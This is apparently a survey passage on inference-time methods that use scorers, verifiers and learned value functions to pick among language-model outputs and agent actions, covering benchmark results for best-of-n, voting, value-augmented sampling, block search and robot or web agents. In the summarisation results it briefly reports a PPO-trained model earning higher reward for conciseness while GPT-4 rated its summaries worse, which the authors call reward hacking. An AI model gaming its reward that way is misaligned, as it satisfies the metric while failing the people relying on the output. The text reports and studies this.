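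Li and Zhu (2026) took an intermediate approach in *HSRM*. Their scorer is a small neural network of about two million parameters that reads the hidden states only at the end of each reasoning step. For each Llama model below, they trained one such scorer and one that reads text, and used each to choose among eight solutions. Selection accuracy here is the hidden-state scorer's success rate divided by pass@8.

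| Benchmark and base policy | Text scorer | Hidden-state scorer | Pass@8 | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 40.3% | 48.4% | 72.2% | 67% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 81.1% | 93.0% | 87% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2% | 88.3% | 96.0% | 92% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 26.5% | 30.1% | 61.4% | 49% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 43.4% | 47.9% | 76.3% | 63% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3% | 56.8% | 87.1% | 65% |

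The pattern is the same as Q-probe's. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, 13% of problems had no correct candidate, and on another 30% the selector passed over a correct one. Raising the number of candidates, n, from 8 to 64 with Qwen3 models from 2025 added at most 1.2 points on GSM8K and MATH-500. Recall cannot fall as n grows, so wherever it rose, selection accuracy fell and cancelled most of the benefit.

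Li and Zhu also ranked the Qwen3 models' answers by simple rules, using length, number of steps and several measures of the model's confidence. In each of 16 settings, they compared their scorer with whichever rule did best there. The scorer did better in 12 settings, tied in 2 and never led by more than 2.4 points. This comparison favours the rules, because no one would know in advance which rule to use, but it still shows that much of the gain on these benchmarks is possible without a learned value function.

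Qwen3 can also write a long deliberation before its answer. The hidden states in that deliberation poorly predict whether the final answer is correct, perhaps because they can reflect an approach that the model later drops. Li and Zhu measured the probability that a correct solution scores higher than a wrong one for the same problem, where 0.5 is chance. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, this probability rose from 0.67 to 0.88 when the scorer used only the part after the deliberation, but accuracy at n = 8 rose only from 86.3% to 87.0%. Better ranking cannot help when all eight solutions are right or all are wrong.

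### Whether scorers learn the problem or the answer

The later studies differ on which loss is best. Li and Zhu trained their scorer to rank correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, this gave 85.9%, against 83.9% for cross-entropy, which is consistent with Q-probe's result. On MATH-500, the difference was only 0.3 points. Guo and colleagues found the opposite order on MATH, with 57.5% for cross-entropy and 57.0% for a pairwise loss, but this difference is too small to show which loss is better.

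The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. A scorer with more weights and more training problems can learn which answers are right as well as which problems are hard. Q-probe's results fit this explanation, since the policy-gradient loss led cross-entropy by six points with 464 training problems but by only two on GSM8K with 7,473.

The weakness persists in newer coding models. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested several ways to predict, without running the code, whether programs by Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b are correct. Predictors trained on one benchmark often worked on another, but largely by identifying problems on which the model tends to fail. They had limited ability to rank programs for the same problem.

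Such a predictor can score very well on a standard test. In the earlier example with pass rates of 90% and 10%, a scorer that recognises only the type of problem ranks a random passing program above a random failing one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. When both programs were written for the same problem, the figure is 50%. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both figures. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses a stricter test with n = 32, measuring selection only on prompts that have at least one correct and one incorrect sample.

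### Verifiers and majority votes on reasoning models

For questions with short final answers, returning the most common answer is a strong alternative to a learned selector and needs no training. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared the two methods using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025. Their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier scores each solution with the preceding reasoning removed. They trained it to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, and discarded problems on which all ten training solutions were right or all were wrong.

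| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Highest-scored of 32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Most common answer of 32 | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Verifier and vote combined | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The vote beat the trained verifier on all three mathematics sets. The best overall method combines the two methods. It groups the solutions by final answer, averages the verifier's scores in each group, and subtracts a penalty of 0.5 · ln(n)/(m + 1), where m is the size of the group. At n = 32, an answer that appears once loses 0.87 and one that appears ten times loses 0.16, so a single overrated solution rarely wins.

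The verifier improves only modestly on the vote. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so its lead of 2.5 points is less than one problem. Scoring 32 solutions takes about 2% of the computation needed to write them. A verifier that writes out its own reasoning about each solution takes over 50% more computation than writing the solutions did, and Montgomery and colleagues found it worthwhile only when a lot of computation was available. Voting requires answers that a program can match exactly, so it does not carry over directly to essays or code.

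A verifier can also determine when to stop sampling. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a trained 8-billion-parameter verifier first checks two answers, and the base policy generates more answers only if the verifier classifies both as wrong. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, this method reached 77% accuracy using three quarters of the tokens that voting used.

### Stronger judges and larger gaps

Recent results on harder tasks show that the share of the possible gain captured depends strongly on the judge. *Blind Spots* (2026) had language models score 32 complete attempts at each of its computer-terminal tasks. A single attempt succeeded 42% of the time, and pass@32 was 85%. The large model GLM-5.2 captured 53% of the gap between those two rates, for a success rate of about 65%. Small models captured 28% to 31% of the gap from the same attempts.

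Selection without a trained judge also often captures only a small share of the possible gain. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), models generate 100 candidates per input when translating machine code back into readable source code. A perfect selector would beat a random pick by 16 to 33 points, depending on the setting. Choosing the candidate that the model itself found most probable captured 21% to 35% of this gain in three of four settings, and almost none in the fourth. Q-probe's 36% on MBPP is just above that range, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

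A verifier strong enough to pick better answers may do better still by answering the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examines this for questions about videos. In some cases the verifier was more accurate, and cheaper to run, when it solved the problem without reading the candidates. When the majority vote had already reached the best result seen for a set of candidates, verification did not help and sometimes made results worse. Selection helped only when the vote left room for improvement and the verifier was clearly stronger than the base policy and came from a different model family.

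A benchmark can help in choosing among existing reward models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured how well 113 reward models pick correct answers, mostly one from four. They then had each model choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B, a small open model, on seven other tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. The reward models' average scores on the benchmark and on these tests had a correlation of 0.87. The benchmark was a much poorer guide to choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning. Reward models with high benchmark scores often gave poor results there when they were built from a different starting model than the policy.

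## Experiments that apply values during text generation

A program that scores only finished responses has to generate every bad response in full. Scoring partial text, as in sequential Monte Carlo, lets the program drop a bad beginning early.

Suppose a response has four parts, and the base policy writes each part well half the time, whatever came before. Only one response in 16 is good throughout, so best-of-4 on whole responses, with a perfect judge, finds a good one 23% of the time. If the program samples four versions of each part and always keeps a good one when there is one, it succeeds 77% of the time while writing the same amount of text. This improvement depends on judging unfinished text accurately. If the program keeps a good version only 70% of the time when there is one (a random pick would do so 53% of the time), success falls to 19%, below the 23% for best-of-4.

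### Early methods

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text would have a desired attribute, such as formality. At each step, the method multiplies the base policy's probability for each possible next token by the classifier's predicted probability for the text with that token added. By Bayes' rule, these products, rescaled to sum to 1, are the base policy's probabilities given that the finished text has the attribute. The method improved results on completing couplets, keeping to a topic and making translations more formal.

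Snell and others proposed implicit language Q-learning in 2022. It learns from a fixed collection of texts with rewards, and the texts need not come from the base policy. Han and colleagues explain that its Q function estimates the reward under a policy that maximises reward with no penalty for diverging from the base policy. A token can therefore have a high value because an excellent continuation exists, even if the base policy would rarely write that continuation.

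Controlled decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, instead trains a scorer to predict the average reward of the base policy's continuations. One of its two training methods follows FUDGE and uses the finished response's reward as the target for every partial response. In the other, CD-Q, the target for each partial response is the average of the scorer's predictions one token later, weighted by the base policy's probabilities. The target is the actual reward only at the end of the text, so information about the reward spreads backwards during training. The training texts can come from any source.

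With a small PaLM 2 model from 2023, choosing token by token with these scorers worked well when the reward was reply length, but it barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing among blocks of tokens improved them much more.

### Value-augmented sampling

Han and colleagues also applied values token by token, in a method called value-augmented sampling. They sampled responses from the frozen model, scored them with a reward model, and trained a separate network to predict the average reward, rather than the soft value, from each partial response.

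A good opening sometimes leads to a bad ending by chance, so the final reward is a noisy training target for early positions. The training method, TD(λ), addresses this by mixing the final reward with the network's own predictions at later positions. The prediction j tokens ahead gets a weight of (1 − λ)·λ^(j−1), and the final reward gets the remaining weight. The target is the final reward alone when λ is 1, and the prediction for the next position alone when λ is 0. Han and colleagues mostly used 0.95. At the start of a 100-token response, this gives the final reward a weight of only about 0.6%, and most of the target comes from predictions within the next few dozen tokens. Setting λ to 0 made the results slightly worse.

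At each step, the program finds the k most likely tokens under the base policy and runs the value network on the text with each one appended. It then multiplies each of these tokens' probabilities by exp(V/β), where V is the resulting value. It multiplies the probability of every other token by exp(V̄/β), where V̄ is the average of the k values.

Leaving the other tokens' probabilities unchanged would amount to giving those tokens a value of 0. If the k scored tokens all had negative values, these unlikely tokens would become more likely only because they had no scores. Performance dropped considerably when Han and colleagues removed the average value.

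A Q network that outputs values for all 32,000 tokens in one pass would take much less compute than running a value network k times. Han and colleagues tried several versions, but none worked as well. Rare tokens hardly appear in the training data, so their Q values are close to arbitrary, and the program sometimes chooses tokens based on them. Considering only the k most likely tokens helped, but performance began to degrade once k exceeded about 2,000.

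#### What the top-k rule excludes

The rule still allows unscored tokens to be sampled, but the value function cannot favour any one of them. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1% and a value of 1, and every other token has a value of 0. With β at 0.1, scoring the whole vocabulary would raise the token's probability to 96%. If the token falls outside the top k, its probability stays at 0.1%. This is a recall failure at the level of a single token, and a better value function cannot fix it. It may do little harm if the same idea can begin with a likelier word; otherwise, the only remedy is a larger k.

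Some versions exclude the other tokens completely. Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, which gave them scores for only the five most likely tokens, so their program always picked one of those. On a task that involved writing calls to a home-search tool, a value network with 1 billion parameters raised the success rate from 17.4% to 27.9%, or from 62.8% to 84.5% when the prompt included a worked example. Five tokens were evidently enough for much of this task, which has a small set of commands and a fixed format.

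#### Cost and results

Let m, r and v be the computation that the base policy, a reward model and a value network need to process one token. For responses of the same length, the costs are in proportion to:

- Single sample: m
- Best-of-n: n · (m + r)
- Value-augmented sampling: m + k · v

In the summarisation experiments, the base policy and the value network were both LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters, the reward model had 0.78 billion, and k was 20. Best-of-128 therefore takes about 142 times as much compute as one unscored sample, while value-augmented sampling takes 21 times as much. A value network with 1 billion parameters would reduce the latter to about four times. In a chat task, GPT-4 preferred replies generated with a value network of that size to the base policy's replies 68% of the time, although larger networks did better.

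These figures measure computation, not latency. Best-of-128 can generate all its responses in parallel, while value-augmented sampling needs k scores before it can choose each token.

GPT-4 judged one-sentence summaries from the different methods. The percentages show how often it preferred the one from value-augmented sampling.

| Compared with | Attribution | Main ideas | Conciseness | Average |
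|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 73.1% | 77.0% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 64.8% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| FUDGE | 59.2% | 61.1% | 58.8% | 59.7% |
| Best-of-128 | 49.7% | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.1% |

Each column is a separate experiment with its own reward. Attribution means the source supports everything in the summary. On conciseness, PPO earned a higher reward than value-augmented sampling, but GPT-4 rated PPO's summaries as worse, which Han and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. On chat, value-augmented sampling performed about as well as best-of-128.

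More accurate value estimates led to text with higher reward. When Han and colleagues increased the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 responses, the value network's squared error on held-out partial responses fell from 0.852 to 0.676, and the reward of the steered model rose from 0.287 to 0.411.

Scoring partial text with an ordinary reward model avoids this training but can work badly. ARGS (Khanov and others, 2024) adds such a score to each candidate token. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ARGS lowered the average reward of Qwen3-1.7B on general instructions from 1.81 to −9.57, while a trained value network raised it to 5.53. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-1,024 with ARGS and with RE-Control, which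 trains a value function and uses it to adjust the model's internal state at each token. Both methods got lower rewards than best-of-1,024 in all 12 combinations of dataset, base policy and reward model. But they also generate far less text, so the comparison does not show which method makes better use of computation.

### Steering only the uncertain tokens

Many tokens, such as the second half of a word, are almost fully determined by the preceding text, so a value function can only do harm there. Suppose the base policy gives the right token a probability of 99% and a wrong one 1%, and the value function overrates the wrong one by 0.3. With β at 0.1, reweighting raises the wrong token's probability from 1% to 17%. Such errors can accumulate over hundreds of tokens.

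Hu and colleagues apply values only where the base policy is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, the average of −log p over the possible next tokens. It is 0 when one token is certain and 1.1 nats when three are equally likely. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the program reweights the most likely tokens by value. Otherwise, it leaves the base policy's probabilities unchanged.

Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens usually gave the best results on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Steering more brought no gain and sometimes reduced the reward. The best uncertainty threshold was close to 1 nat across models and tasks, but models were more uncertain on harmful requests, so the same threshold led to more steering on those requests. Steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens worked less well. Steering only the first tokens of a response was competitive for safety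 when few tokens were steered, but the benefit soon levelled off as more were steered.

In most settings, steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Hu and colleagues also combined the two methods by sampling several steered responses and keeping the best. This matched the quality of ordinary best-of-n with one-sixth to one-third as many passes through the language model.

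Part of the improvement comes from the loss used to train the value network. It requires the network's predictions to match the final reward on average over the response, rather than at every token as the usual loss does. When every token was steered, Qwen3-1.7B's reward on general instructions was 5.53 with the new loss, compared with 3.13 with the usual one. The new loss lets individual predictions vary, which helps distinguish good tokens from bad ones. But a prediction is then not necessarily an estimate of future reward, so the theory of tilted distributions doesn't directly apply.

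The reward model used to grade the results is from the same series as the one used to supply the training rewards, so the two may share errors. GPT-4o's judgements on some of the settings showed the same trends. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is an imperfect guide, because a model can assign high probability to a token that later turns out to matter.

### Choosing among blocks

In the block-wise version of controlled decoding, the program samples n continuations of a fixed length from the base policy, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats from there. The value function scores each block once instead of many tokens at every step. Users also see the first block as soon as the program chooses it, while with best-of-n they wait for whole responses.

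When the reward was length, Mudgal and colleagues got about the same reward and divergence from the base policy with six candidates per block as with best-of-50. The bound on best-of-n's divergence, summed over blocks, shows how this is possible. Choosing among six candidates adds at most 0.96 nats, so three such choices add at most 2.9, which is also the bound for one choice among 50.

Length is an unusually easy reward to predict. On helpfulness and summaries, the block-wise method improved on the base policy but did not match best-of-n, possibly because its scorer, CD-Q, was less accurate than the reward model used to train it. On held-out pairs of finished chat replies, CD-Q picked the one people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

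#### Block size

Short blocks allow early correction, but the candidates all continue the same text and have less room to differ. A few tokens may not show which candidate will lead to a better answer, and the program can't undo a mistake in a block it has kept. Longer blocks give more variety and more evidence to the value function, but the program discards more text when it rejects one. If each block is a full response, the method is the same as best-of-n.

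Experiments seem to disagree about the best block size. Mudgal and colleagues tested blocks of up to 32 tokens and found that shorter ones generally gave a worse win rate for the same divergence. But in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), choosing among four 16-token blocks at a time earned more reward (worst-case reward when there were several objectives) than choosing among 16 whole 256-token responses.

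The two results are compatible because they hold different quantities fixed. Sixteen choices among four candidates can move the policy up to 10.2 nats from the base policy, while best-of-16 can move it only 1.8. Short blocks therefore allow much stronger selection for a given n, but they look worse at equal divergence.

#### Long reasoning

The best blocks were far longer for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before answering. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens on problems from the mathematics contest AIME 2024. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best with each of three sampling budgets. Responses were limited to 16,384 tokens, so this block size allowed at most four choices per response.

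The value model has 1.5 billion parameters. Its training data came from solutions by four DeepSeek models of different sizes. Each solution was cut at four random points, and the smallest model continued it from each point. At every token of these continuations, the value model learned to predict whether the solution would end up correct, incorrect or unfinished. This gave 2.5 million examples without anyone labeling individual steps.

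During the search, the program samples n blocks, keeps the half with the highest values, and extends each with two new blocks. Keeping many partial solutions preserves more variety than continuing from only the best one. With larger budgets, the program also runs several independent searches. At the end, it takes a value-weighted vote among the final answers.

| Base policy (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen) | n | Single sample | Most common answer | Value-guided search |
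|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 256 | 19.4% | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7B | 128 | 38.2% | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14B | 64 | 49.8% | 59.6% | 61.0% |

These are averages over four contests with 30 problems each. Most of the improvement comes from voting. For the 1.5B model, weighting the votes by value without any search gave 43.2%, so choosing blocks during generation added only 2.5 points, not much more than the variation between runs. But when Wang and colleagues chose the blocks at random and kept the weighted vote, accuracy was lower at every budget, which suggests that the value model helps the search. Searching brought no similar benefit when the program returned the single highest-valued answer instead of taking a vote.

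Some of the gain may come from more responses finishing within the length limit. Up to half of the base policy's responses reached that limit, often without an answer. The search shortened the average response from 12,793 tokens to 11,219.

The advantage over voting was smallest for the 14B model, and on AIME 2025 the search did worse than voting, scoring 59.6% against 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the value model, which was trained on the 1.5B model's endings, was less reliable on the larger model's reasoning. The 14B model was also tested with the smallest n.

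They estimate that the value model adds 0.024% to the computation needed for generation when both models have 1.5 billion parameters. But that estimate counts only one token per block, although the value model has to read every token. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one with a model of the same size, so the total is closer to double the computation of generation alone. Reading is faster than writing because the model can process many tokens in parallel, but comparing the search with plain voting at equal n still gives the search an advantage in computation.

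### Drafting steps with a smaller model

Guided speculative inference, by Geuter and colleagues, reduces the computation needed to generate the candidates by having a small model draft reasoning steps for a large one. The program adds β · log(p_large/p_small) to the reward of each of n drafts, to correct for the different probabilities that the two models give that draft, and then chooses one by reweighting. If the chosen draft's corrected score is below 0.5, the program discards all the drafts, and the large model writes n steps of its own.

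With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and n = 16, the program accepted the small model's step 91.5% of the time. It took 1.21 seconds per step, compared with 1.82 when the large model wrote everything, and its accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms. Its solutions had slightly more steps, so time per problem fell by less than time per step. The largest reduction in total time was 28%, with n = 4.

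Geuter and colleagues prove that, without the fallback to the large model, the method approaches the large model's tilted distribution as n grows, provided the small model gives some probability to every step the large model might generate. However, this result is too weak to explain their experimental results. With rewards between 0 and 1 and their β of 0.05, it guarantees a divergence below 1 nat only with about 10^17 candidates per step, even if the two models are identical, and they used at most 256.

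The fallback made the method clearly more accurate, though the gain shrank as n increased. It also discarded some correct steps because the large model would have worded them differently. The 7-billion-parameter reward model that scored every step took a significant share of the running time, so a smaller scorer would probably save more time.

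## Experiments that choose an agent's next action

An agent often takes ten or more steps before it receives any reward. Each choice also determines which situations the agent meets next, including some that were rare in the value function's training data.

### The value of an action depends on later choices

Suppose a shopping agent has found a jacket in the wrong colour. Buying it now earns a reward of 0.5. Opening the options page earns nothing, but the next action there earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The base policy proposes the right action 20% of the time.

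Opening the page has a value of 0.2 if the base policy makes the next choice alone. The value rises to 0.36 if a perfect selector chooses between two candidates, and to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, if it chooses among five. A value function that assumes the best possible next action gives a value of 1.

The correct value depends on n, the number of candidates per step. A selector that uses the first estimate buys the wrong jacket, although with five candidates it could have earned 0.67 by opening the page. A selector that uses the last estimate opens the page, which is right with five candidates but a mistake with two.

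Values that assume the base policy will finish the task are cautious, but if they are accurate, picking the highest-valued of n sampled actions at every step does at least as well on average as the base policy. Suppose the program selects only the first action. The expected reward is then the average of the highest Q among n candidates, which cannot be lower than the average Q of a single candidate. The same argument applies to each later action, from whatever state the earlier ones lead to. If the values are inaccurate, selection can do worse than the base policy.

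### Three ways to learn Q from recorded episodes

The simplest method, Monte Carlo, labels every action in an episode with the final outcome. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used it for robot arms in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their base policy takes camera images and an instruction and outputs short sequences of movements. They ran it 100 times on each simulated task, recorded successes and failures, and trained a network with under a million parameters to predict the outcome from the situation and the proposed movement.

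Monte Carlo labels are unbiased but uninformative. If the third of ten actions ruins a task, all ten get the label "failure". The labels on the last seven are correct, because the task was already lost, but they don't help the network tell good actions from bad ones. The recordings also contain only one action for each situation, so a network can predict outcomes well by recognising hopeless situations. Some of the Q-probe scorers learned which problems were hard because of the same weakness.

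Temporal-difference learning, which value-augmented sampling applies to tokens, works in the same way for actions:

Q(s, a) ← immediate reward + γ · (estimated value of the next state)

The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. This method can combine episodes. If one episode goes from A to B and then fails, and another succeeds from B, the move from A to B still gets credit. But prediction errors also spread backwards, and taking the maximum over next actions favours actions whose values the network overestimates.

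Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Your Generalists*, trained a Q function this way on about 175,000 recorded robot episodes. They treated every episode as a success and gave each step a reward of −1 except the last three, which got 0, so actions that lead to a quick finish have higher values. Their main training method, Cal-QL, limits overestimation by lowering the values of actions outside the data, though not below the estimated value of a reference policy.

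The third method is tree search, which tries several actions from the same state and so compares them directly. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, built a tree for each training task in up to 30 rounds. In each round, they picked a promising branch, sampled five next actions and played them out. A node's value is the average reward of the attempts that passed through it. They then paired each action on the best path with the lowest-valued alternative at the same point, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to prefer the action on the best path. An action's score is proportional to log(p_trained/p_reference), where p_trained and p_reference are the probabilities this model gives the action after and before the preference training.

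In *QLASS*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) also built trees, but gave each action the value of its best explored continuation, discounted by 0.9 per step. This is the optimistic estimate in the jacket example. They branched only in the early steps and stopped expanding branches that ended with no reward. They rescaled the values in each tree to run from 0 to 1, which removes some of the difference between easy and hard tasks. They then trained a network to predict the rescaled values.

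### Early systems for text games and kitchen robots

In 2020, Yao and others introduced CALM, a system for text adventure games, where players type commands such as "open the chest". They fine-tuned GPT-2 on transcripts of people playing and then froze it. At each turn, GPT-2 proposed up to 30 commands and a Q-network, which learned each game from scratch by playing it, picked one. Over 28 games, CALM's average score was 69% higher than that of the best earlier method that also had no list of valid commands.

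A 2023 successor by Sudhakar and others also trained GPT-2 during play on selected moves from the game. This reduced the need for human transcripts and can raise candidate recall, which a Q-network alone cannot do. But the base policy is then no longer frozen, and the updated models did not consistently transfer to other games.

SayCan, a robot system from 2022, chose each action from a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or going to the table. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be for the instruction, and a value function estimated the chance that the robot could carry it out from its current position. SayCan multiplied the two estimates and chose the skill with the highest product. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time, compared with 67% without the value function. Nakamoto and colleagues note that SayCan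 used values for high-level choices, while their own method applies them to a robot arm's individual movements.

### What a random choice can test

An agent with a selector adds a value function to the original agent, but it also samples several candidate actions, perhaps at a different temperature or with different prompts. One way to isolate the effect of the value function is to compare this agent with one that samples candidates in the same way and chooses among them at random.

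If the candidates are independent samples, choosing one at random gives the same distribution as drawing a single sample. The random-choice control should therefore perform the same as a frozen policy that also samples. This control is most informative when the original agent always takes its most likely action, because sampling alone can then change the results.

| Study and task | n | Frozen policy | Random choice | Value function |
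|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, WebShop, Phi-3-mini | 5 | 30% | not tested | 61% |
| Lin and colleagues, ALFWorld (unseen tasks), Llama-2-7B | 2 | 67.2% | not tested | 82.8% |
| Nakamoto and colleagues, simulated eggplant task | 50 | 49% | 49% | 84% |
| Nakamoto and colleagues, real robot | 50 | 24% | not tested | 44% |
| Hsieh and colleagues, simulation | 2 | 78.8% | 77.5% | 82.3% |
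| Hsieh and colleagues, real robot | 2 | 44.7% | not tested | 67.3% |

WebShop is a simulated online shop that gives partial credit, so its figures are average rewards as a percentage of the maximum. The other figures are success rates.

### Language agents with values from tree search

Zhai and colleagues compared a scorer that learned from pairs of actions with one that learned from pairs of whole trajectories. They did not test random choice.

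| Candidates per step | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer trained on pairs of actions | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Scorer trained on whole trajectories | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Only the scorer differs at equal n, so the 11-point gap at n = 5 is good evidence that the quality of the values matters. Choosing at every step with learned values also did better than running five complete attempts and keeping the one with the highest true reward, which gave 0.50.

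The same value function, trained on Phi-3-mini's actions, also raised the average WebShop reward of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.48 to 0.60, of GPT-4o-mini from 0.49 to 0.64, and of GPT-4-turbo from 0.58 to 0.64. On HotPotQA, where agents answer questions by searching Wikipedia, Phi-3-mini's score rose from 0.20 to 0.35 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.31 to 0.44. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4-turbo gained only 4 and 6 points, which could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points with 100 test questions.

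Lin and colleagues started from a Llama-2-7B model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on expert episodes. They tested it on WebShop, ScienceWorld (simple experiments in a simulated laboratory) and ALFWorld (household tasks described in text).

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Best of six attempts by true reward | 67.9 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
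| ETO (preference training on whole episodes) | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 66.4 | 82.8 |

PPO training lowered the model's performance on ALFWorld far below where it started, so PPO is a weak baseline there. ETO is a better baseline, and QLASS clearly outperforms it only on ALFWorld.

Two features of the design make it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the value function. First, the fine-tuned agent always took its most likely action, while QLASS sampled at a temperature of 0.7. In one ALFWorld episode, the fine-tuned agent kept opening and closing a fridge until it ran out of steps. Random sampling could break some of these loops without any value function. (In this episode, the Q network did rate the repeated action poorly, giving closing the fridge a value of only 0.10 at a point where cooling the lettuce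 had a very high one.) Second, on WebShop, QLASS used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the instructions to make the candidate actions more varied.

Second, the QLASS algorithm can run several guided attempts and return the one with the highest true reward, which a user would not normally know. Lin and colleagues gave the search methods equal budgets but did not specify how many guided attempts the main results used. With two candidates per step, a budget of six ordinary attempts would cover about three guided ones. A random-choice control with the same number of attempts would settle both questions.

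### Critics built from the language model's own judgement

A critic does not have to learn from rewards. In LAC, the method of Dong, Duan and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making of Large Language Models via Actor-Critic*, the language model imagines what would follow each candidate action and then judges it. The score is

Q = log(P(GOOD)/P(BAD))

where the two probabilities are those the model gives to the words "GOOD" and "BAD" as its next output. The program picks the candidate with the highest value of p0(a) · exp(αQ), where p0(a) is the model's own probability for the action and α corresponds to 1/β. This is the most probable candidate under the tilted distribution. The model also writes short reflections on its earlier actions, a skill it learned from only 18 example episodes.

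LAC beat standard prompting by a wide margin on ALFWorld, but that comparison changes both the reflections and the critic, so tests that remove only the critic are more informative. The table gives success rates on WebShop and on two tasks from BabyAI-Text, where an agent moves around a small grid.

| Base policy | WebShop, without → with critic | "Go to", without → with | "Pick up", without → with |
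|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 21% → 32% | 34% → 46% | 26% → 26% |
| Gemma-7B | 46% → 46% | 52% → 76% | 56% → 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 39% → 39% | 52% → 66% | 34% → 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 31% → 32% | 38% → 70% | 30% → 36% |

The critic added about 20 points on average on "go to", but the average on "pick up" was 36.5% with or without it. Dong and colleagues chose α separately for each model on "go to" and then kept it for the other BabyAI tasks, which favours the "go to" result. However, the critic helped on "go to" at all five values of α they tried, so tuning is not the whole explanation. On WebShop, the critic raised the success rate substantially for only one of the four models.

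They also found that the critic's scores tend to rise during successful ALFWorld episodes and fall during failed ones. This shows that the scores follow progress, but choosing an action requires scores that distinguish between the candidates within a single step.

*CB-Agent* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula but learns the score from expert choices. It fits a linear scorer on a frozen Qwen3 model's features to make the expert's action at each step of an episode more probable than the alternatives. It standardises each feature across the candidates, so the scorer can respond only to differences between them. The scorer predicts the expert's action, not the reward that will follow, and needs no reward data. In a control experiment on ALFWorld, the learned score performed better than the model's own probabilities alone. Critics can also give their evaluation in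 words, as in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), where the model uses the criticism to revise its action.

### Software environments that cannot be rewound

Tree search during use requires an agent to return to earlier states and try other actions. This is easy in a text game and often impossible on a live website. Software engineering agents work in containers, isolated computer environments whose running programs and changed files are hard to save and restore at every step. Sequential Monte Carlo, which Hwang and colleagues use for agents, has a similar requirement because resampling copies partly finished trajectories.

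In 2025, Zainullina and others studied two strategies that avoid this problem. In one-step lookahead, the agent proposes several actions, a learned Q function scores them, and the program runs only the highest-scoring one. In trajectory selection, the agent makes several complete attempts, each in a fresh container, and the Q function determines which one to submit. Starting over is much easier than restoring an intermediate state, and the discarded attempts have no effect outside their containers.

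On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, choosing single actions and selecting whole trajectories together roughly doubled the success rate of a fine-tuned Qwen-72B model, to 40.8%. The gains with GPT-4o were similar. The combined figure does not show how much of the gain came from choosing single actions. Trajectory selection is closer to best-of-n on finished answers, because the Q function compares runs only after the agent has completed them.

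### Robots

Robot policies often fail through small errors of timing or position, such as releasing an object too early. Nakamoto and colleagues sampled 50 movements at every step from Octo, an open robot policy, and executed the one that a learned value function scored highest. Across six real-world tasks with 20 trials each, the success rate rose from 24% to 44%. In simulation, a single value function raised the average success rate of all five policies they tested, but three of them improved by only one to three percentage points.

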